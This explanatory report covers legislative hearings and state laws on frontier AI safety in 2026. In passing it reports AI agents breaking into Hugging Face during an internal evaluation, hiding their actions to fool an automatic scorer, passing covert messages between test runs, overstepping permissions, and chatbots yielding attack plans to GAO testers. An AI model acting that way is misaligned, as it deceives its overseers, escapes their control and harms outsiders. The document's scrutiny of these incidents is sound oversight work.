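Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has the firmest plan for a hearing on AI risks. She said on 18 November that one of her first hearings would cover those risks and ways to improve safety. She had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to find out how criminals and terrorists could use ordinary AI products. GAO investigators posed as users in spring 2026 and obtained plans for an attack in the United States from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in less than 12 hours, as Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator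 vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Two of the products produced plans for bombings with mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid.

The four companies largely replied that they were continuing to refine their safeguards. That answer will be harder to give at a hearing, because this time senators will have test results that did not come from the developers. But the GAO's evidence concerns people who misuse a released product, and it dates from the spring, so the companies can say they have since replaced the models involved. It includes little about what models do during a developer's own tests or when staff use them internally. To learn about that, members will still need answers to the questions in the August letters.

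Some observers doubt that the new majority will press developers very hard. Legum (2026), in *Will the new Congress stand up to Big Tech?*, points to Democratic leaders' funding from the technology industry and political ties to it. But several of the party's new members won by promising to restrain the industry, even though its billionaires had spent more than $800 million, mostly to help Republicans. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for a ban on recursive self-improvement and for a halt to the release of more advanced models until federal rules exist. He will be able to ask the question that OpenAI and Anthropic left unanswered in August.

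Some senators did not want to wait until January. On 24 November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. According to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), Mark Kelly of Arizona immediately called for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies", and Sanders repeated his demand for a pause. Both companies have acknowledged safety problems and indicated they are willing to slow some of their work. Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year. In May 2025 he had told Altman that nobody in the room was proposing European-style pre-approval.

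## What did British MPs ask four developers in October 2026, and what were they told?

On 22 September 2026, sixteen months after Schatz gave that assurance, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence on 13 October. The same day, it announced in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) that its questions were likely to include whether the law should require safety tests before a model's release. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party, so its complaints about the government come largely from the government's own party.

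The committee had been preparing for at least a week. On 16 September Byrne wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about regulation. The same day, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had alarmed US senators, had been invited to give evidence to Parliament. Coxon was not on the witness list for 13 October. Narayan told Byrne he welcomed the plan for a hearing. He also confirmed that he had not written to his Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, so his newspaper article was the only policy statement he could offer.

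The committee invited the four companies, and all four sent someone. Press coverage made the invitations sound like orders. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) described an "urgent" hearing.

### The questions announced in September

The committee first asked whether companies should decide which models are powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or whether the law should make testing before release compulsory. The two options can overlap, since a law could require tests for every model above some level of capability and still leave each developer to judge whether its model had reached that level. METR's doubts about Anthropic's AI-research threshold show how difficult that judgement can be. The word "independent" appears only in the first half of the question, so a company could agree to compulsory testing and mean tests that it runs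 itself.

Second, the committee asked whether the companies would accept a duty to report serious safety incidents. It gave four examples: deceptive behaviour, models getting round safeguards, models copying themselves without permission, and evidence that human control may be failing. OpenAI's agents had plainly got round safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face. The Meta and Google cases are less clear, because people had mistakenly left those models connected to the internet. A company could argue that its model had got round no safeguards, deceived nobody and stopped when it should, even though it had broken into a real business. The committee did not mean its list to be complete, but a law would need to cover harm to outsiders whatever its cause.

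The committee did not specify who should receive the reports. A confidential report to a government body would let officials warn other developers about a fault. Publication would also let customers, researchers and MPs judge the company. A developer might accept confidential reporting but resist publication, so a yes to mandatory reporting would not have made its position clear.

Third, the committee asked what stops competition between companies, or between countries, from causing "a race to the bottom in safety", in which each developer cuts its precautions for fear that a less careful rival will get ahead. It also asked which international requirements should be mandatory. Britain has limited power to prevent such a race alone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged in its November report on gaps in the UK's rules that most of the leading models come from companies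 headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

None of the announced questions were directly about internal deployment, superintelligence, or when a company would stop developing a model. Members could still raise these subjects, but the questions about testing concerned models being prepared for release, which would leave out research models like OpenAI's.

### The former employees

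Members met in private at 1:15pm on 13 October and opened the session to the public at 2pm. The witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) has three panels, starting an hour apart. The first had four researchers:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group
- Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher
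- Steven Adler, also formerly of OpenAI and now chief scientist of Guidelight AI Standards, which he co-founded
- Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI and now co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution

Kokotajlo and Adler made the charges that drew the most attention, according to *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026). Some were based on their own experience at OpenAI, and others were judgements about what the industry was doing or would do.

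| What the witness told MPs | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo felt pressure "to mince my words a bit" in public | His own experience at OpenAI |
| Some of OpenAI's internal research and forecasts never came out because the company stopped their publication (Kokotajlo) | His time at OpenAI |
| People at OpenAI resisted describing its technology as "dangerous" (Adler) | His time at OpenAI, which ended in late 2024 |
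| OpenAI "would not behave responsibly" in creating superintelligence (Kokotajlo) | A forecast, and his reason for resigning |
| The industry is building more powerful models without knowing how to control them (Kokotajlo) | A judgement about present methods, including those of companies where he had not worked |
| The industry's tolerance of risk is "catastrophically high" (Kokotajlo) | A judgement about how likely a disaster is and how much risk is acceptable |

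The two men's first-hand accounts were mostly about what OpenAI's staff could say and publish, not about how the company tested and contained its models, the subjects that had brought the companies before Parliament. The accounts still matter because MPs learn much of what they know about a developer from its own publications. If a company holds back research and softens its staff's language, MPs should take little comfort from the lack of a published warning.

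The evidence is also old. Adler left OpenAI nearly two years before the session, and he acknowledged that its culture may have changed since. OpenAI's public report on the Hugging Face attack suggests that the company has become more willing to call its technology dangerous. But a company can talk more openly about danger in general and still be reluctant to release the details of a particular failure, as Hawley and Casar both complained.

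Adler's main point does not depend on the date. He told MPs that whether the technology is dangerous "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous".

Kokotajlo's forecast is harder to assess because superintelligence does not exist yet. The summer's events are mixed evidence, since OpenAI returned hastily to testing in July but later delayed training runs. MPs could see a problem with the present arrangements without settling this question, because the decision to resume testing was OpenAI's alone.

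A former OpenAI researcher told MPs that an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. Koopman's wording leaves open whether this was the employee's estimate of the danger or a level of danger the employee thought tolerable. The second would be a much more serious charge against Anthropic. Either way, this is one person's opinion, passed on by a former employee of a rival company, and not a finding about Anthropic's models or policy.

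### The four companies

The companies' representatives followed at 3pm, and the committee put the former employees' evidence to them straight away. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, who is a member of the House of Lords. OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon, a vice-president who holds the equivalent job there. Meta sent Rob Sherman, its vice-president for global policy, and Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter, a senior director.

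A policy executive can explain what laws a company would accept, but is less likely to know why engineers let a test continue after an alert, and probably cannot promise that the company would stop training a model. Congress had at least heard from Altman and Amodei in person, though not since the attack. Even if MPs asked only the three announced questions, an hour for four witnesses would have given each company about five minutes per question, including follow-ups.

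Most of the specific charges concerned OpenAI, so only Duff Gordon, of the four, could answer them from inside the company. Given Adler's caveat, his obvious defence was that the culture had changed. MPs could test this by asking what research OpenAI had declined to publish since 2024 and who had decided. The charge of excessive risk-taking applied to all four companies, so a change of culture at one would not answer it.

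Byrne said the next day that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included his statement in an announcement that does not quote the four representatives or identify which company took which side. Their answers are in the recording of the session, which the committee put online and promised to follow with a transcript.

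Byrne spoke of disarray while using the session to justify a new inquiry, so he had a reason to make the disagreement sound dramatic. His description is still plausible, because the companies already had different records on the most important subjects.

Before MPs questioned them, Anthropic and OpenAI had both accepted in Washington that the law should play some part in testing. They had not settled whether a failed test should keep a model off the market. If it did, a government would be deciding which models a company may sell, which Altman had opposed in 2025, whereas compulsory testing without that consequence mainly produces information.

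The companies had handled the year's incidents differently, so a new duty to report incidents would not have affected them all in the same way. Google had already done most of what a duty to inform victims would have required, but it would have had to change its conduct under a duty to inform the public.

In September Amodei publicly called for companies to "pace the frontier", a phrase that Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland later repeated to the committee (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Slowing down is a weaker commitment than stopping, and Amodei addressed his call to companies in general. If Anthropic would slow down only when its competitors did, MPs can infer little from its willingness about what it would do alone. The useful question for each representative was what test result would make the company stop even if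 nobody else did.

House Democrats had asked in writing how often models deployed internally overstepped their permissions, and got no figure. British MPs could repeat a question as soon as a witness avoided it, but a policy executive could truthfully reply that he did not have the figure with him.

**Plans for superintelligence.** Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had given House Democrats a commitment on recursive self-improvement, which was no longer a remote possibility. White reports that METR found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research, and Anthropic broadly agrees. Seven weeks after the session, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement to keep humans involved.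 His position is clearer than the one Anthropic gave Congress in August, but he accepts that the process will happen and seeks to control its speed.

*AI giants face UK parliament over safety and regulation* (Smith, 2026) reports that on the day of the hearing MI5 raised a different danger, naming the misuse of AI as a potential threat to national security. Its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, said rogue actors were interested in using AI for reconnaissance, methods of attack and biological weapons. Safeguards on released products are the main defence against such misuse. They would not have stopped the models that attacked companies over the summer, because developers had switched some of those safeguards off for testing.

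### AISI and the officials

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, appeared on the last panel with Cat Little, the senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, who is responsible for science, innovation and growth at the business department. Narayan's job as AI minister is split between those two departments.

AISI tests the companies' models, so it was the obvious witness to ask whether their accounts were accurate. But it also depends on the companies' cooperation, so it has reason to be tactful about them in public. MPs also had grounds to ask about AISI's own precautions after the Mythos 5 incident during its testing.

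The officials had more basic questions to answer. Five weeks earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had written to Narayan to ask what the government had discussed with developers about models that bypass containment, and how confident it was that developers' tests before release were good enough. In the letter, published by the House of Commons, she also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was to take a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest. MPs could reasonably want to know how close the government was to developers when judging whether it trusted them too much.

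According to Byrne, the three senior officials admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". More than two years had passed since Labour's manifesto promise. The quotation is Byrne's description of their evidence, but it fits Narayan's letter from three weeks earlier. Civil servants speak to committees on behalf of ministers and cannot announce a policy that ministers have not agreed, so the admission reflects the Cabinet's position more than the officials' own.

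Narayan had told Byrne that he looked forward to meeting him in October, but he was not on the panel, so MPs could not ask him to defend that position. The government stayed silent until 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the committee chairs on the Liaison Committee that he had "something significant to say about AI" (*Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026).

### An inquiry with no closing date

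The committee originally arranged the session as part of its work on Britain's economic strategy for AI. The day after it took place, the committee announced that the session had opened a separate long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee chose to publish narrow calls for written evidence, each with its own questions, and to keep the inquiry open after individual pieces of work end. Committees often begin an inquiry with a general call and finish with one report. The Committee plans to use hearings, letters, visits and short reports as each subject requires, timed to influence decisions by the government, regulators and companies. It will also record its recommendations and witnesses' commitments, and return to questions that witnesses have not answered.

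This suits a subject in which a company's explanation can change within weeks. An open inquiry also makes a vague promise riskier for a company, because the same MPs can ask a year later whether the company kept it. Byrne soon followed up in this way by asking Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on the company's research (Byrne, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The drawback of narrow calls for evidence is that the committee has to know what to ask. In May 2026, few MPs would have thought to request evidence about message boards used by AI agents.

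One early task is to compare what witnesses say about testing and incident reporting with the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Cybersecurity laws usually require an organisation to report attacks on its own systems. In the Hugging Face case, that organisation would have been Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the intrusion, but OpenAI held the information MPs most needed. To help in such cases, the bill would have to place a duty on the developer whose model carried out the attack.

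In November the committee also returned to its question about a race to the bottom. It called for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, are both members.

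## How have state legislatures and other parliaments questioned developers?

California has required frontier developers to report certain serious incidents since January 2026. When its legislators questioned OpenAI and Anthropic that August, they could ask, unlike British MPs, whether a law already in force covered what had just happened. The law probably didn't cover it, partly because legislators had narrowed the bill a year earlier to satisfy its opponents.

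### How California wrote SB 53

The law is Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. His stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut down a dangerous model. OpenAI's letter *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. In July 2025 the State Assembly's privacy committee added mandatory third-party audits to the bill despite the industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said that developers would define their own safety protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them". The audits would have let an outsider check whether developers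 followed their protocols.

They were dropped by the end of the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes that Wiener accepted to meet opponents' concerns.

| Subject | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
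| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Developers publish them | Developers send summaries to the state in confidence |
| Reportable incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | More categories require it |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, on advice from the state's technology department |

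Developers differed over what they wanted from the bill. In an 11 August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have left the state little to enforce. OpenAI already had a federal agreement and had announced the week before that it would sign the European code. Lehane argued that federal testers have access to sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks. That is a fair point about testing, but a weaker reason to excuse a company from publishing its safety plans.

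OpenAI got a small part of this. The bill allowed California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with federal rules instead, if those rules were at least as strict, but signing the European code would not count.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. But the company worried that the computing-power threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted the bill to require more detail about developers' tests and let regulators update the rules. Only days earlier, Wiener had removed the attorney general's power to make some of those updates.

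Three trade associations objected to details of the bill in a joint letter. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also complained that a company might not know all the facts within the 15 days it had to report an incident. Anthropic's changing account of its own incidents in 2026 shows that they were right about this. But the bill already let a developer amend its report later, which deals with the problem without making the state wait.

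Their best argument was that a small company can build a dangerous model, and they cited China's DeepSeek as an example. The experts Newsom had asked for advice after his veto had given the same warning about thresholds based on a company's size.

The committee held its last hearing on the bill on 11 September. Diane Dixon, its vice-chair, asked Wiener, "Why aren't the large platforms taking a position on this legislation?" He replied that he couldn't speak for them and that they weren't there. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that a lobbyist for Anthropic gave her name and her client's support, four business groups spoke for the bill's critics, and no developer answered questions. The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1, and Newsom signed it on 29 September (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB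 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main requirements apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does to reduce the risks. The company must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them.

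The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries. California can therefore get information that House Democrats requested by letter but did not receive, although the companies decide how to carry out the assessments.

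A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
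- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

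Under these definitions, the model break-ins of 2026 were probably not reportable as losses of control, since nobody was hurt. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable as deception. OpenAI's agents hid what they were doing, and the test was not meant to elicit deception, but they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. A company could argue in good faith that it had nothing to report.

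### OpenAI and Anthropic in Sacramento

Two California Assembly committees questioned the companies in Sacramento on 10 August 2026, the same day House Democrats sent their letters. Jacqui Irwin, who chairs the select committee on cybersecurity, said the committees had arranged the session before the incidents became public. Their background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), set out three aims: to examine how AI was changing cyber attack and defence, how researchers measure the risks, and how ready California was.

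OpenAI sent John Lindsay, who leads its strategic security engagement, and Anthropic sent Kyla Guru, its cyber threats policy manager. Irwin asked each what had happened and what they had learned. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Lindsay blamed three unusual conditions: agents had improvised a way to pass information between test runs, the internal research model was highly persistent, and the tests ran with reduced safeguards. He said these did not represent normal use of OpenAI's models.

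His explanation made the attack sound like an unlucky combination. He did not mention the agents' messages in May, which the company disclosed later in August.

Irwin then asked whether OpenAI had stopped testing until it changed those conditions. Lindsay said it had halted the evaluations concerned, redesigned the test environment, and was restarting work only once it was comfortable with the security. Bauer-Kahan asked what he meant by independent advisers. Lindsay named CrowdStrike, a security company, and the outside researchers studying the agents' behaviour, and said twice that OpenAI did not want to mark its own homework. He didn't mention the limits OpenAI had set on what those researchers could examine.

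Guru stressed that "Claude did not break out of a sandbox", because an outside testing firm had left an internet connection open. She told the members that the models had believed they were still in an exercise, an explanation Anthropic withdrew a month later. She also said that Claude had been told it had no internet access but realised that it did, which was already a reason to doubt that explanation.

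Bauer-Kahan asked whether developers should now keep such tests off the internet. Guru said that Anthropic had done so for the time being, but that a test needs some realism to show what a released model could do. The company was building monitoring so that it could resume tests with internet access. This was one of the more useful answers of the morning because Guru described a trade-off and acknowledged that Anthropic was still working out the right balance.

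Irwin also asked what technological change had produced such capable hacking models so suddenly. Guru answered that a model that gets better at writing software also gets better at finding flaws in it. If so, developers cannot easily improve their coding tools, one of their most profitable products, without also making their models better at hacking.

Bauer-Kahan had helped to pass SB 53 but was its sharpest critic in the room. She said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", and that the law's definitions left "gaping holes" because a serious cyberattack might do less than $1 billion in damage. She slightly overstated the second point, since a loss of control that injures one person is reportable, but her criticism holds for an attack that only steals data. She then asked who should be liable when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

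Neither witness answered the question about liability or said whether their company was complying with SB 53. Guru, who said she worked on the technical side, suggested lowering the computing threshold because one of the models involved in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and lets regulators consider other criteria. Lindsay said he was not a policy expert and could not yet classify the Hugging Face attack in legal terms, but offered to follow up after the investigation.

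Two months later in London, the companies sent policy executives and had the opposite problem. Legislators need to question both kinds of witness together.

Jeff Gonzalez, a Republican member, complained that companies were informing the legislature only after incidents. He asked what the legislature could do beforehand. Lindsay described OpenAI's partnerships with other organisations, and Gonzalez pressed him again, saying "tell me what you need from me". Guru asked for money to build tests that simulate California's own critical networks. Lindsay asked for more invitations to such discussions.

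Both witnesses also spent much of their time on programmes that give government agencies and utilities access to their companies' security tools. That was relevant to a hearing on the state's defences, but it left less time for questions. Members asked about the present concerns of hacking, testing and critical infrastructure, and did not raise recursive self-improvement or superintelligence.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

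On 21 August, eleven days after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. At the hearing, Lindsay had listed rules OpenAI supported, including risk assessments and tests before release, but had not mentioned monitoring during training.

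The request addressed a weakness, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. But a developer that noticed such an attack sooner might still not be required to report it unless California also widened its definition of an incident.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he said the safeguards might also be necessary. His objection is fairly weak as long as the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would be stronger if legislators extended those duties to start-ups, which OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt in 2025.

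Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was more critical of the industry's change of position. "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails", he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI made its request near the end of California's legislative session, and it was doubtful that the changes could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor training if they failed. In a separate policy statement, it reported that it had expanded monitoring during training and tests in which models use software tools, so it already does at least part of what the proposed duty would require.

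The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection scheduled a hearing for 27 October, titled *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*, to review how the law was working.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, published in November 2026. The legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The current law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, the same as in California. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to publish a framework.

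The shorter deadline could matter in practice. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026 and published its findings a week later. If the incidents had met the legal definition, a 72-hour rule could have required a first report before Anthropic finished searching, while California's 15-day rule would have given it time to finish.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than they would have under a requirement that California had removed. California's legislators were reconsidering the subject, also in July 2026, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up a bill to create a state commission on AI safety standards,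 described in the committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

After OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the lawmakers behind all three state AI safety laws wrote jointly to the leading developers. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the companies to negotiate an agreement to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with third parties verifying compliance. They said the pact should not replace legislation. Wiener had to ask because SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking its own published rules but does not let the state make one slow down.

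## Can a committee compel what a developer does not volunteer?

Most committees get their evidence by asking for it. Developers usually send someone, though that person may not know the answers to the committee's questions. Some people refuse to attend, as Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, did for a Senate hearing in June 2026. The House of Commons can order almost anyone in Britain to appear, but it can do little to those who refuse. Congress can go to court or seek a prosecution, but only if the majority party wants to.

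### The power to send for persons, papers and records

The Commons gives its select committees the power to "send for persons, papers and records". For committees that scrutinise a government department, such as Liam Byrne's business committee, this power is in Standing Order No. 152. The power covers private companies as well as public bodies, with no exemption for commercial secrets.

A committee first invites people to give evidence, and nearly everyone accepts. If someone refuses, the committee can vote to order them to attend or hand over a document, and a House official can deliver the order by hand. The committee cannot punish someone who still refuses, so it reports the matter to the whole House. The House can then ask its Committee of Privileges whether the refusal was a contempt, meaning an act that obstructs Parliament's work, and vote on the answer.

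After that vote, the House has few options. It last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. If MPs tried either today, they would probably face a challenge under human rights law, since they would be both accuser and judge. That leaves a formal reprimand. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to appear before the Commons culture committee in 2018. The House found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019. He became the prime minister's chief adviser less than four months later.

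A reprimand might matter more to a company that sells to the British government. But the Committee of Privileges thought the penalty too weak, and in 2022 proposed making it a criminal offence to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse. Parliament has not created that offence.

A summons also has no force abroad. When Mark Zuckerberg declined the culture committee's invitations in 2018, its members could only threaten to summon him the next time he entered the country. Facebook sent a policy executive, Richard Allan, instead. The same month Allan appeared, the committee had much more success with Ted Kramer, whose software company was suing Facebook. Kramer was visiting London with access to internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The committee sent an official to his hotel with an order to hand them over, and he did. It published about 250 pages of them in December.

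The heads of the leading AI developers are in the same position as Zuckerberg because they live in the United States. A committee can summon their British managers, but those managers may not have the document MPs want, or may not be allowed to release it.

Allan was also a member of the House of Lords, as is Lord Booth-Smith, who represented Anthropic at the October session. The Commons cannot summon members of the Lords, so Booth-Smith could decline to come back, though the committee could summon one of his Anthropic colleagues instead. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose him for this reason.

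Misleading a committee is also a contempt, with the same weak penalty. Committees can put witnesses on oath, which makes a deliberate lie perjury, but they rarely do.

### Subpoenas

Committees of Congress can issue subpoenas on subjects within their responsibility. In many House committees the chair can issue one alone, while some Senate committees need a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. The minority can't issue one by itself because the majority party holds the chair and most of the votes, so the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 couldn't compel the companies to answer.

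The US Constitution does not mention subpoenas, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress may compel private citizens to provide information because it cannot legislate well without it. Since the power exists to support legislation, a subpoena must serve a "valid legislative purpose", as the Court repeated in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020). Congress may not use one to conduct a prosecution or to expose someone for the sake of exposure.

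A committee does not need a finished bill to meet this test. It could easily defend a subpoena about how much AI is speeding up AI research, since members are already proposing to restrict the development of advanced models. A demand for an executive's private messages would need a clearer link to a possible law.

If someone defies a subpoena, Congress has three ways to respond.

| Method | Who has to act | What can follow | Main weakness |
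|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The full House or Senate, then federal prosecutors | Up to a year in prison and a fine | Prosecutors may decline the case |
| Civil lawsuit | The House or Senate, then a federal judge | A court order to comply, with penalties for disobeying it | It can take months or years |
| Inherent contempt | The House or Senate alone | Its own officers detain the person | Neither chamber has used it since the 1930s |

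Whether criminal contempt of Congress is prosecuted depends heavily on who runs the Justice Department. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a House subpoena. But the department declined to prosecute Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, whom the House had also held in contempt. If a Democratic House voted in 2027 to hold a technology executive in contempt, the Trump administration would decide whether to bring charges.

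A lawsuit avoids that problem but takes time. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, for documents about how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. He refused, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court. A judge ordered him to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena.

American witnesses also take a greater legal risk if they lie. Perjury requires an oath, but section 1001 of the federal criminal code applies to unsworn witnesses too. It covers anyone who, in a committee's investigation, knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, spoken or written, or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

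An honest mistake is not an offence, so Anthropic could have given Congress its July explanation of what its models believed and withdrawn it in September without breaking the law. The statute also refers to investigations under a committee's authority, so it may not cover a company's reply to a letter that members sent on their own behalf, which is another reason for a committee chair to send the questions.

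### What METR found at Anthropic

The best test so far of what a committee can obtain concerns a report that Anthropic had invited. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks. Reuters reported that month that people were already arguing about how much of such reviews should be public.

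METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

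METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models. Anthropic's models were also nearing the maximum score on many of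 the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave these estimates little weight, because a researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

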